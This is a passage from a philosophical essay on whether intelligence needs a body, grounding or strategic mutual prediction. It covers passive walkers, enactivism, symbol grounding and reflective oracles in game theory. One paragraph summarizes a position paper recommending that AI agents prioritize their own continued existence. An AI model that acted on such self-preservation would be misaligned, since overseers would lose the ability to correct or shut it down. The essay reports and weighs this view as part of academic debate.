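1. Someone starts it by hand at the top of a gentle slope. The standing leg rolls forward over its curved foot and carries the hip along.
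2. The free leg hangs from the hip and swings forward like a pendulum.
3. When the two legs are at equal and opposite angles, the front foot lands. The impact uses up some of the machine's energy.
4. The legs swap roles. As the machine descends during the next step, gravity replaces the lost energy.

The weight and shape of the swinging leg set the timing of the steps, without a clock or program. A step takes nearly the same time whether it is long or short.

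The walk also corrects itself. McGeer explained this with a simpler object, a wagon wheel without its rim, which rolls downhill from spoke to spoke. Suppose the wheel keeps 70% of its energy of motion at each landing, and the slope adds 3 units between landings. A wheel that leaves one landing with 7 units reaches the next with 10 and keeps 7, so it rolls steadily. A wheel that starts with 10 units has 9.1 after one landing and 8.5 after two, while one that starts with 4 has 4.9 and then 5.5. Both approach 7 units because a fast wheel loses more energy in each impact than a slow one. McGeer's walker settles at a similar rate, with each step on a 2.5% slope cutting an error in its speed to about 70% of its previous size.

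*Essentials of Dynamic Walking*, a study of two-legged robots, explains that the standing leg is always toppling, like a pole on its end, but this isn't a problem as long as the whole walking cycle is stable. A designer who tried to keep the robot balanced at every instant would be solving a harder problem than walking requires.

Collins, Wisse and Ruina (2001), in *A Three-Dimensional Passive-Dynamic Walking Robot with Two Legs and Knees*, removed the extra legs and used the machine's shape to deal with the new ways it could fall. Curved rails under the feet guide its sway from side to side, and each arm swings with the opposite leg to cancel the twisting of the body. The walker is 85 cm tall, weighs 4.8 kg and uses 1.3 watts as it goes down a 3.1-degree slope at about half a metre a second. Honda's P3, a 130-kg humanoid robot that controls the angles of its joints, used about 2,000 watts,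 which is more than 50 times as much per kilogram.

The comparison overstates the walker's advantage, since the P3 didn't need a slope and could make many other movements. *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) describes three robots that use small power sources in place of gravity. They walk on level ground with less control and less energy than other powered robots. However, BioEd Online's *Robots toddle along with human efficiency* reports that two of them, from Cornell and Delft, could only go forwards.

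Passive walkers are good evidence that a theory of intelligence can overstate the role of choice. Someone who saw one only on film might think it planned every step. The walkers are weaker evidence that intelligence needs a body, because they make no choices. If settling into a steady gait counts as intelligence, so does a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl. The intelligence in the design came from people, who spent weeks adjusting the two-legged version before it could walk down a five-metre ramp, and even then it reached the end only twice before they added arms. The machines do show that a suitable body leaves a planner with much less to do.

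### The body as a kind of computer

The roboticist Oliver Brock (2024), in *Intelligence as Computation*, agrees that the body contributes something distinct to intelligence, but he thinks this contribution is itself computation. He counts a physical process as computation if it contributes usefully to an agent's behaviour, so a springy foot that finds a stable position on uneven ground computes, as nerve cells do. Brock's laboratory built a soft robotic hand that can shift objects between its fingers with almost no digital computation, because its material gives way in the right places.

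Brock distinguishes several kinds of computation, including digital, neural, quantum and mechanical. He thinks they can probably all compute the same things in principle, but with very different efficiency. A quantum computer, for example, could efficiently factor numbers that are too large for a digital computer to factor in practice. Similarly, soft fingers can easily handle contacts that would be laborious to calculate.

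Brock therefore considers "embodied intelligence" a poor term. A computer chip is a physical object, so every intelligence has a body in that sense. And some robots have limbs that do nothing he would call mechanical computation. If the joints are very stiff and the motors fast and strong, the program alone determines how the robot moves, at least until it touches something that gives way.

Brock suggests that an agent works best when it shares a kind of computation with its environment. For example, a hand and a cup share mechanics. A stock-trading program and its exchange are both digital, so by the same reasoning the program would gain nothing from having hands. If Brock is right, a strategist could in principle do without limbs, though it might do much worse in some games without them.

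The proposal's drawback is that it lets "computation" cover almost anything. Brock excludes processes that don't affect the agent, such as gas clouds in a distant galaxy. But a heartbeat contributes to everything an animal does, so the heart would count as helping to compute a chess move, which is odd. The equivalence between kinds of computation also applies only to working out an answer. A digital computer can calculate where a foot should land, but it can't take the step without a foot.

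Brock's account also leaves out part of what the term originally meant. He quotes the definition by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, whose book *The Embodied Mind* (1991) founded enactivism. They held that thinking depends on the kinds of experience that come from having a body, and that the body's abilities belong to a wider biological, psychological and cultural setting. Soft fingers might do mechanical computation without having any experience.

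### Having something to lose

Enactivists connect thinking to staying alive. A living cell constantly rebuilds the parts that keep it going, a process they call autopoiesis, or self-production. If the cell runs out of sugar, it stops existing. So sugar is good for the cell itself, whatever an observer thinks. Ezequiel Di Paolo and other enactivists argue that this need to keep going gives an organism its goals and determines what it notices.

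The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio gives feelings a similar role. In his view, they reflect how well the body is staying within the limits it needs to survive, and they guide choices. He studied patients with damage to the front of the brain who still did well on intelligence tests but had blunted emotions and made ruinous decisions. This is evidence about human brains, which evolved to use such signals, and a machine that had never relied on feelings might not need them to decide well.

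The argument from stakes challenges the starting point of game theory. Game theorists take payoffs as given and leave for later the question of where they come from. A computer can work out Holmes's best odds in the chase to Dover, but it loses nothing if he dies. On the enactivist view, this means the computer is only calculating for Holmes, who is the one playing the game.

In *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, Dan Bruiger (2021) applies this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. He counts a system as embodied only if it depends on its environment for its existence, so that events matter to it. Having hardware isn't enough. Animals learn from rewards because they already want food or comfort. Bruiger argues that a reward makes no difference to a machine unless something the machine values depends on it. Until then, the machine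 is a tool, and its goals and intelligence belong to the people who made it.

Legg and Hutter left open whose goals an intelligent agent pursues. Bruiger suspects that a machine able to pursue any goal, but with none of its own, may be a contradiction in terms. Such flexibility might require an agent that looks after itself, and people couldn't count on that agent to serve them. He therefore recommends building powerful tools instead.

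Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *Position*, start from a similar idea but recommend the opposite. They argue that language models don't care about the truth, and that AI agents should prioritize their own continued existence and their ties to people because this would teach them why truth matters. But their idea of embodiment is broad enough to include a network router that senses and adapts to traffic, so a bodiless strategist could easily qualify as embodied.

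Rafiee and Sutton (2026) offer a more recent defence in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*. Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and he co-wrote *Reward is Enough*. In the new paper, he and Rafiee ask whether any given AI system can judge its own success as it acts, and whether the standard of success is its own. A reinforcement learning agent can judge its own success because it learns from the consequences of what it does, but the standard is not its own because someone else writes the reward function.

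Rafiee and Sutton also hold that perceiving is a way of acting. They borrow the example of a system that has learned from videos that traffic lights go from green to yellow to red. It can predict the next colour, but if the light breaks, it has no way to decide what to do. They say that language models likewise imitate human data and can't evaluate their own output without outside signals. That describes learning from text better than it describes later training, such as the self-play in which Liu and colleagues rewarded a model for winning games. Even in self-play, though, the rules of the game determine what counts as success.

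The paper leaves open whether embodiment in AI requires a robot body or could include a software agent with digital tools. It also leaves open whether self-maintenance would mean maintaining a charged battery, working hardware or something the agent has learned. Until enactivists settle these questions, nobody can test whether a machine with stakes of its own would be more capable. *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (Tan and Jaiswal, 2023) argues more firmly that AGI requires embodiment, and that a system without success in the real world wouldn't convince people it was AGI. The second claim is about what would persuade people, and they could be wrong.

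### Whether stakes are necessary

Every intelligence that biologists have studied belongs to a living body, but this doesn't make a body necessary for all intelligence. Until people built balloons and aeroplanes, everything that could fly under its own control was alive. Bruiger anticipates this comparison and says that birds and aeroplanes have more in common than aerodynamics, because a creature's wish to get from one place to another is behind both. That is true, but the wish belongs to the passengers, and the aeroplane flies without having one. Similarly, people may want intelligent machines for human reasons, but that doesn't show that the machines need wants of their own.

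Bruiger defines intelligence biologically as the ability to survive. This makes every living thing intelligent and ties intelligence to life from the start, so the ambitious claim becomes too easy to establish. Yet he also accepts that a self-driving car could become as reliable as people want without being an agent. If a machine without stakes can drive as well as one with them, then stakes don't affect how good the driving is, though they do affect whose purposes it serves and perhaps whether anyone should call it intelligent.

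Someone who measures intelligence by success can also treat survival as one difficult goal among others. Orseau and Ring scored their Game of Life agent on survival, but their formula would work as well with a different score. Enactivists would object that the programmers chose the score. But gliders can destroy the agent whatever the score is, so its existence depends on its surroundings even though it is only a pattern on a grid. If that dependence is what matters, a being could have stakes without a physical body. Bruiger would not accept this example, because he denies that computer simulations of embodiment have so far produced real agents.

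People also pursue goals that have nothing to do with their own survival. A dying woman who writes a will may think hard about how her children will react to it and to each other. This is strategic reasoning, though its results will come after her death. An enactivist can reply that she learned to care about her children through a lifetime in a living body. That is plausible, but it leaves open whether a machine could acquire goals in another way.

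## The case that intelligence needs contact with a world but not a body

A middle view is that an intelligent agent doesn't need a body, but it does need to act on a world outside itself and find out what its actions did. The agent could be a program acting on the internet. This view grew out of an older worry about how symbols get their meaning.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more unknown words. An adult might succeed by drawing on a first language and knowledge of the world, as people have with ancient scripts. But Harnad thinks nobody could learn a first language this way, and a program that only rearranges symbols according to their shapes has nothing except the dictionary. The symbol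 grounding problem is the question of how the symbols could mean something to the program itself, and not just to the people who read its output.

In Harnad's solution, seeing horses leaves a system with internal copies of their shapes, which let it judge how alike two horses look. These copies blend into one another, so the system must also learn which features reliably separate horses from donkeys. The word "horse" then names whatever has those features. If the system has learned "stripes" in the same way, it can learn "zebra" from the description "horse with stripes" and recognise the first zebra it meets. Most words can therefore get their meaning from other words, as long as a basic set gets its meaning from the senses.

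This seems to require at least a camera, and Harnad leans towards requiring more. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a conversation with GPT-4, he contrasts a machine that can match people only in words with a robot that can also match what they do, and whose words are grounded in that ability.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. A neural network that learned to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would connect the word "dog" with the sight and sound of dogs. But it would have only recordings, as a language model has only text, and linking one recording to another doesn't link either to a dog. In their view, an internal state is about a thing if it carries information about that thing and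 if evolution or learning gave it the function of doing so. Nerve cells that detect edges in a scene meet both conditions, and a cell that fires when there is no edge misrepresents the scene. A system without limbs could meet them too.

### Four properties of intelligence

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, extend the idea from words to intelligence as a whole. They define an agent as something that senses and acts continuously in an environment, with its actions affecting what it senses next. Grounding ties symbols consistently to things outside the symbols, and embodiment is spatial presence in the physical world. Their argument runs as follows:

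1. An agent is intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience. Ma and Narayanan check this list against five established definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's.
2. Motivation needs grounding. An agent with a goal has to rank some situations above others, and patterns among symbols contain no such ranking.
3. Prediction doesn't need grounding. Language models predict text well enough to pass as people in conversation, and they learned to do it from statistical patterns.
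4. Understanding causes needs grounding and interaction. The agent has to act and see what changes, in an environment with consistent rules.
5. Learning from experience needs grounding too, because the agent must tell better results from worse ones. It also needs a way to move towards the better ones, which programs have found by trial and error in chess and Go.
6. None of the four properties needs a body, so intelligence doesn't need one. Three of them need grounding, and prediction alone doesn't satisfy any of the five definitions, so intelligence needs grounding.

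Their main example is an agent that must earn a set amount of money by a deadline. It is a language model on a server, with files for memory and the ability to write its own tools. It might sell code fixes, process data or charge for access to software it has written. It tracks which of these pays best, then expands that one or tries something new. A cooperative person sets the goal, transfers money and gets past checks that keep out bots, but acts only on the agent's instructions.

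Suppose the agent raises the price of a code fix from $40 to $50, and sales fall from ten a day to seven. Its daily income drops from $400 to $350. The agent has learned something about cause and effect by acting, and it can judge against its target that the change was for the worse.

A critic could say that the agent borrows the helper's body. But a chess player who competes by post relies on the postman's legs, and nobody would count those legs as part of the player's intelligence. Still, the helper and the customers have bodies, so the example supports only the claim that an agent can be intelligent without its own body in a world built by people who have them.

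### How much the definitions decide

The conclusion about bodies is better supported than the conclusion about grounding. If the four properties are enough for intelligence, and one agent without a body could have all four, then intelligence doesn't need a body. But the four properties may not all be necessary for intelligence, so even if having all four requires grounding, intelligence may not. Ma and Narayanan rule out intelligence that consists only of prediction, but not intelligence that combines prediction with, say, deduction from axioms.

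They also use "grounding" both for the link between a word and what it refers to and for whatever makes some situations better than others for the agent. Coelho Mollo and Millière list five senses in which researchers use the word, and none of them refers to a source of value. A learner could know exactly what "money" refers to and not want any, and a program can learn from a reward without having any symbol for what the reward measures.

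The third premise has a smaller problem. Chat models usually learn from human ratings as well as text, and Ma and Narayanan count those ratings as grounding. A chat model that passes as a person is therefore poor evidence of what prediction can do without grounding.

Their definition of embodiment decides much of the question in advance. They say the agent runs on a physical server but isn't tied to it, because the agent's behaviour comes from its internal logic. By that reasoning, a robot's control program has no body either, since it could run on another robot of the same model. The real difference between the robot and the online agent seems to be the kind of environment they deal with.

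Ma and Narayanan's definition of intelligence doesn't require emotion, consciousness or the ability to invent new goals, which they treat as features of human intelligence. An algorithm that cares about nothing can therefore still be intelligent. Bruiger defines intelligence as the ability to survive, which excludes that algorithm, and neither definition gives the other side much reason to change its mind.

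Other recent work gives the body a larger role. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) proposes that general intelligence requires embodiment, partly because every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body. The same reasoning would once have ruled out aeroplanes. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) defends the more moderate view that a body provides mental structures that training on language alone can't provide. Ma and Narayanan could accept this view, because their agent also learns from the results of its actions.

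### Programs and the machines that run them

Bennett objects to treating intelligence as a property of software because a program does nothing until a machine runs it. Ma and Narayanan reply that computers are Turing machines, so their physical form doesn't influence their computations. Turing machines are idealised computers, and a universal one, such as Legg and Hutter's reference machine, can simulate any other, so moving a program to different hardware needn't change its answers.

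Like the functionalists' answer to Bennett, this reply shows only that an agent doesn't need any particular machine, not that it can do without one. It also leaves out time, as Legg and Hutter's measure does. The online agent has a deadline, and on a slow server it could compute exactly the right offers too late to make any sales. Ma and Narayanan avoid this difficulty by assuming that computing power and energy cost almost nothing.

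They could reply more simply by accepting that every agent runs on something physical. A server has no limbs and doesn't have to rebuild itself to keep going, so it isn't a body in the enactivists' sense, and admitting that it is physical wouldn't weaken the argument.

Ma and Narayanan have a stronger, though limited, answer to the complaint that digital worlds contain too little detail. They cite a theorem that a recording can capture a signal exactly if it takes more than two samples per cycle of the signal's highest frequency. People hear up to about 20,000 cycles a second, so slightly more than 40,000 samples a second are enough for sound. But a recording of a tennis match can't respond to a new shot, and an agent learning about causes needs a world that responds to actions nobody has recorded. Such a world is much harder to supply than detail.

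### Thought without senses

Chalmers (2024) argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that a mind could think without any contact with a world. He calls such a being a pure thinker. It has never been able to sense anything and has no mental images. The idea resembles the floating man of the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who comes into existence fully grown in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that he feels nothing, and is still certain that he exists. Because the floating man has senses, even though he isn't using them, Chalmers instead imagines an AI system with no inputs or outputs that thinks about arithmetic and proves that there are infinitely many primes.

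Chalmers argues that we can conceive of such a system, and that what we can conceive of is possible unless something counts against it. He finds only reasons to think that *some* thoughts depend on the senses, the body or the environment. The concept of red may require sight, and the concept of water may require dealings with water, but "two" doesn't seem to require anything similar. He doesn't regard this as conclusive. He also thinks that a human born with no senses would very probably never learn to think, so the argument concerns which minds are possible and leaves open how one could develop.

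A pure thinker could consider the idea that another thinker exists and work out Holmes's best odds in the chase to Dover. But it couldn't think about Moriarty in particular, because nothing connects it to him, and for the same reason it couldn't play a game against anyone.

If pure thinkers are possible, they are a problem for the claim that intelligence needs grounding, since proving theorems surely takes intelligence. Ma and Narayanan could answer that a thinker who tries a proof, sees it fail and tries another is getting feedback, with mathematics as its world. But if mathematics counts as a world, requiring contact with a world would rule out almost nothing.

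Language brings a pure thinker much closer to being a player. Chalmers describes a being that sends and receives words but has no other senses. It can think about Barack Obama because sentences about him reach it through a chain of speakers that leads back to him. It could never fully grasp what red looks like. It can also bargain, bluff or play chess using only words. Chalmers claims that a lack of senses doesn't prevent language models from being beings of this kind, but he doesn't claim that they are.

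### The body as a teacher

Goertzel (2004), in *Post-Embodied AI*, argued that a mind doesn't need a body in theory, but that it would be foolish to build one without a body. One of his examples is the sentence "Ben gave Izabela the ball." To infer that Izabela now has the ball, a program needs to know that after X gives Y to Z, Z has Y. Someone can type in that rule, but the program also needs to know that Ben no longer has the ball, though he might still have a cold after giving it to her. Every rule needs further exceptions, and people can't list most of what they know. A program with a body could learn many of the exceptions by watching people give each other things.

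Goertzel proposed combining a body with conversation and a supply of ready-made facts. He doubted that a program could get common sense from ordinary writing, because understanding the writing already takes common sense. Language models overcame this problem by learning to predict enormous amounts of text. His doubts about typing in rules have held up better than his view of how much a program would need a body. Twenty-two years later, Ma and Narayanan still expected artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems, because consistent digital worlds are hard to build. So far, training on text has produced broader abilities than work with robots has.

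Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that a program that learns only from human writing and approval can't discover ideas that its judges undervalue. A program trained on the beliefs of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and thinking for longer wouldn't correct that mistake. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn over months or years from the results of their own actions. If a program writes a cake recipe, a person who has eaten the cake is a better source of reward than an expert who has only read the recipe.

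AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind, is an example of how small the world can be. Its world consisted only of rules for determining whether a proof was valid, with no space or physical objects. The program began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

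Silver and Sutton argue that agents need interaction to surpass people, and a body is only one way to get it. Their agents might run code, read a user's heart rate or operate a telescope remotely. Their claim is narrower than Ma and Narayanan's because it leaves open whether a good imitator is intelligent. They also note that programs which mastered games with one clear reward didn't go on to open-ended problems, and that language models got their breadth from human text. People with bodies wrote that text, so some of that breadth may depend indirectly on bodies.

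### Other players as a world

The middle view largely agrees with the strategic account that intelligence doesn't need a body. The bidders in an online auction can all be programs, each getting feedback from the others' bids. A poker program can learn what a raise does from how opponents respond, without physically handling cards.

But this view implies that recursion isn't enough by itself. A player who reasons "he thinks that I think" needs some information about his opponent and a result that is better or worse for himself, and reasoning alone supplies neither. The need for feedback doesn't make intelligence strategic, either. AlphaProof learned from a proof checker, which isn't a rival, and none of Ma and Narayanan's four properties refers to other minds.

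Other players also give less reliable feedback than a proof checker does. A customer who would pay $60 for a code fix may complain that $50 is too much, because she expects the agent to lower its price in response. To learn from her complaint, the agent has to work out why she made it, including what she thinks the agent will do next.

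## Whether mutual prediction can be made consistent

When a seller and a customer each try to work out what the other expects, their beliefs may be inconsistent with each other. This would be a serious problem for the view that intelligence is strategic recursion, because a definition of intelligence should allow both players in an interaction to be intelligent.

The game of matching pennies shows the difficulty. Two players each show one side of a coin. One player, Even, wins if the sides match, and the other, Odd, wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic and each predicts the other correctly. If Odd predicts heads, Odd shows tails. But Even has predicted tails and shows tails too, so Odd's prediction was wrong. The same thing happens if Odd predicts tails. However clever they are, two deterministic players who act on their predictions in this game can't both be right.

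If both toss fair coins, as Holmes and Moriarty would with equal stakes, neither can gain by changing. But this doesn't explain why a player would come to toss a coin, since always showing heads does just as well against a fair coin. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone playing rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who has usually chosen rock. The natural reply is paper, not the even mixture that classical game theory recommends. A theory of mutual prediction has to start from what players believe and show how those beliefs could lead them to an equilibrium.

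### Beliefs about beliefs

In 1985 the game theorists Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed that endless beliefs about beliefs need not contradict each other. They started from some fact that the players are unsure about, such as whether a hidden coin shows heads, and built up each player's beliefs in layers:

1. The first layer gives probabilities for the fact itself.
2. The second gives probabilities for each combination of the fact and the other player's first layer.
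3. The third adds the other player's second layer, and so on without end.

Each layer has to be consistent with the ones below it. Suppose Anna thinks the coin is 70% likely to show heads. Her second layer might assign 50% to "heads, and Ben is certain of it", 20% to "heads, and Ben has no idea" and 30% to "tails, and Ben has no idea". This is consistent because the two cases with heads add up to 70%.

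Mertens and Zamir proved, under some technical conditions, that a complete and consistent tower of this kind is equivalent to a single probability distribution over the fact and the other player's complete tower, so a further level would add nothing. The regress is therefore coherent, and a modeller who stops after a few levels does so for convenience or realism.

But a coherent tower of beliefs can still be wrong. If Even holds consistent beliefs in which Odd always shows heads, Even will lose every round to an Odd who always shows tails. To predict well, Even must treat what Odd actually does as possible, and what Odd does depends on what Odd believes about Even.

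### A grain of truth

The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer made this condition precise in 1993. In their model, each player starts by assigning a probability to each strategy the other might be using. After every round, the player shifts probability towards the strategies that best predicted the latest move, then plays a best response to the new beliefs. The beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give some probability, however small, to the strategy the other player is actually using.

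A small grain of truth is enough because it limits the total prediction error. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* cites a theorem that if a player initially gives the truth probability *w*, its average prediction loss, added up over the whole game, is at most log(1/*w*). If *w* is 1/1,024, the limit is 10 bits even if the game never ends, so the errors must shrink toward zero over time.

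Kalai and Lehrer considered a game that repeats forever, in which players see every move and know their own payoffs. They proved that if everyone's beliefs contain a grain of truth, play eventually comes as close as one likes to an *ε*-Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could gain more than a small amount, *ε*, by changing only their own strategy.

Their example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses, a player receives:

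| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting pays 1 more whatever the other player does, yet both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate through some round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The set of such strategies has one for every possible last round of cooperation, and one that never defects first. If you expect the other player to start defecting in round 6, and you care enough about later rounds, your best reply is to cooperate through round 4 and defect from round 5, which is also a strategy in the set. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that the best reply is in the set whatever probabilities a player gives to its members. Both players therefore have a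 grain of truth, and they end up either both cooperating forever or both defecting forever after some round.

However, adding tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, makes the set inconsistent. After both players have defected, a player who might be facing tit for tat could gain by cooperating again to see whether the opponent starts cooperating too, but no strategy in the enlarged set does this.

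Adding the missing reply doesn't solve the problem. If Ben adds Anna's best reply to the strategies he considers, his beliefs change, and his own best reply may change too. Anna may not have considered his new reply, and if she adds it, her best reply may also change. The players need a set of strategies that already contains their best replies to beliefs about which strategies in the set will be played.

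A set containing only one strategy per player, where those strategies form an equilibrium, meets the condition but leaves the players nothing to learn. The set of all strategies contains every best reply, but it is too large for a player to give every strategy a positive probability. The class of computable worlds that AIXI considers falls between these extremes, but it excludes worlds that contain a second AIXI.

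### Why the problem looked unsolvable

The economist John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that, in games like matching pennies, no set of strategies can meet all of these conditions:

- Players can learn to predict every strategy in the set.
- Simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping heads and tails, give another strategy in the set.
- For every strategy that randomises, the set has a deterministic one that uses only moves the first makes with more than some minimum probability.
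- The set always contains a nearly best reply to a player's beliefs.

The conflict arises roughly as follows. Suppose Even has a good deterministic reply in the set. Then the set also contains a strategy for Odd that always shows the opposite side from Even's reply. Even can learn to predict that strategy, and could win every round by predicting it correctly. But Even's reply loses every round against it, so the reply isn't good.

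Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle in 2001 when they changed the payoffs by tiny random amounts. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if heads and tails seem exactly equally good, and after a random change the chance of an exact tie is zero. So the players don't randomise. They either fail to predict each other or fail to act on their predictions, and they almost never reach an equilibrium.

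### Reflective oracles

A program could try to predict another by running it. But if Even's program runs Odd's, and Odd's runs Even's, neither ever finishes. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to a scene in *The Princess Bride*, in which Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by considering what Westley thinks Vizzini will think. (Vizzini dies because Westley has poisoned both cups, so he was also wrong about which game he was playing.)

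In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a device that avoids the endless simulation. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that gives programs answers they may be unable to compute. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the same oracle. It works like this:

1. A program asks whether some program *T*, given some input, outputs 1 with a probability above *p*. *T* may toss coins, and may be the program that is asking.
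2. If the probability is above *p*, the answer is yes.
3. If the probability is below *p*, the answer is no.
4. If it is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

One more rule covers programs that may run forever. If *T* outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops, the oracle may split the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs in any proportion. It then treats the probability of a 1 as some number from 0.3 to 0.5.

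The fourth rule removes the contradiction by letting the oracle answer at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold it is asked about. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite. A fixed answer is always false, because the program outputs 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. Now let the answer be yes with probability *q*, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*. If 1 − *q* were above 1/2, the second rule would require *q* = 1, which makes 1 − *q* equal to 0. If it were below 1/2, the third rule would require *q* = 0, which makes 1 − *q* equal to 1. So *q* must be 1/2, and the program outputs 1 exactly half the time.

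The same thing happens in matching pennies. Let *e* be the probability that Even shows heads, and *o* the probability that Odd does. Even does better with heads if *o* is above 1/2, so Even asks the oracle whether it is and follows the answer. Odd does better with heads if *e* is below 1/2, so Odd asks whether it is.

- If *o* were above 1/2, Even would always show heads and Odd would always show tails, so *o* would be 0.
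- If *o* were below 1/2, Even would always show tails and Odd would always show heads, so *o* would be 1.
- So *o* must be exactly 1/2. Odd shows both sides only if the oracle's answer to Odd is random, which requires *e* to be 1/2 as well.

Both players therefore play the equilibrium, although neither set out to randomise. The oracle answers at random only when a player's options are equally good, so following a random answer never leaves the player worse off.

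This is also how the construction avoids the impossibility results. Consider a strategy that, in round *t*, asks the oracle what the *t*-th program on a list of all programs would do, and then does the opposite. It differs from every deterministic program in at least one round, so no deterministic strategy in the set can match it in every round. The set therefore violates Nachbar's third condition and can meet the other three.

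Wyeth and colleagues reply to Foster and Young that their own construction doesn't allow payoffs to change by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also assign outputs to programs that never stop in a way that makes two options exactly equal in value. Foster and Young's argument therefore doesn't undermine the theorem, but it still applies to players without such an oracle, because nothing keeps their options exactly tied.

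### What converges, and under which assumptions

Leike and colleagues built a set of strategies from all the programs that can consult one reflective oracle. It contains every computable strategy, and also the best replies to beliefs about the set itself. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, later found that the first paper hadn't fully stated or proved the solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supplied a proof. Together the papers cover four situations, in all of which the players share the oracle:

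| What the players know | How they choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The game and each other's strategies | Best response | An exact Nash equilibrium exists |
| The game, which repeats forever with every move visible | Best response to their beliefs | Play comes close to an *ε*-Nash equilibrium |
| Neither the game nor the other strategies | Best response to their beliefs | Play may never approach an equilibrium |
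| Neither the game nor the other strategies | Thompson sampling | The chance that each player is within *ε* of a best response approaches 1 |

The third result may seem surprising, since the players still have a grain of truth. In Leike and colleagues' example from matching pennies, Even repeats heads, heads, tails forever while Odd always shows heads, so Even wins two rounds in three. Odd could win every round by showing the opposite of Even's pattern. But Odd started out almost certain that showing tails even once would bring a reward of 0 forever, so it never tests this. Even has a similar belief about leaving its pattern, so it never switches to showing heads every time. Leike and Hutter used these beliefs to make AIXI follow a foolish policy.

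Thompson sampling prevents this because acting on a randomly chosen theory makes players try things they would otherwise avoid. The players don't need to know at first that anyone else exists. However, they learn to predict only what happens in situations they encounter, so they may respond badly to a move that nobody has made before. The optimal strategies in the first row also cover those situations.

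These strategies are limit-computable, which is weaker than computable. A function is limit-computable if some program can produce a series of guesses that settles on the right answer, though there may be no way to tell when it has settled. For example, a program can guess whether another program will ever stop by answering "no" until the other program stops, then switching to "yes". The guesses are eventually right, but a "no" might still change later.

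Leike and colleagues construct a reflective oracle in a similar way. At stage *k*, their procedure assigns approximate answers to the first *k* questions on a list of all possible questions. It runs the programs in those questions for *k* steps to check for contradictions. If it finds no consistent way to extend its answers, it goes back and changes earlier ones. Each answer eventually settles, but a player who has to move now can't know whether it has. So mutual prediction is consistent in principle, and a computer can approximate it, but a player can't use these results to work out how long to think.

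### The shared oracle

The most important assumption is that all players use the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues doubt that this holds for people and find it hard to justify, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

Agents that use reflective oracles to predict each other can fail to coordinate if they don't share the same oracle. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. One reflective oracle can predict that both will keep left, and another that both will keep right, and both oracles are consistent. But if each driver consults a different oracle, they collide, even though neither made a mistake in reasoning.

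The oracle has therefore chosen one of several equilibria before the drivers start thinking. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* acknowledges the same weakness in its own framework and calls the result "precomputed consistency". This is a considerable concession if strategic recursion is meant to explain intelligence. The players' predictions agree because they have a common source, and the theory doesn't show how players could reach agreement only by reasoning about each other.

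### Agents that predict their own actions

In the work on reflective oracles, a player usually predicts everything except its own choice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by researchers mainly at Google, removes this exception. Its agents have beliefs about "universes" that include both the agent and its surroundings, so they predict their own actions as well as what they will observe.

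An ordinary agent learns about its surroundings from what it observes, but an embedded agent also treats its own action as evidence about which universe it is in. If that universe might contain a similar agent, the embedded agent's choice is also evidence about what the other will do. Agents can be similar because they share an origin, like two copies of one AI model or two animals that share genes, or because they independently found the same solution to a problem. The theory also gives more weight to universes with simpler descriptions. Describing a universe with two identical agents takes only about half the length needed for one with two different agents of similar complexity, so the agents treat copies as a serious possibility from the start.

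Predicting oneself can also replace some planning. Suppose an agent looks one step ahead and relies on its self-model for everything after that. As the self-model learns that the agent always does this, its predictions start to reflect the extra step. Looking one step ahead is then equivalent to looking two steps ahead, then three, and so on. AlphaZero improves in much the same way when its network learns to predict the results of its own search. However, the proof that this leads to unlimited foresight requires a further condition, and the paper shows that the universal beliefs used in Hutter's theory do not meet it. The agent can avoid the problem by planning further ahead as time passes.

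### Playing against a copy

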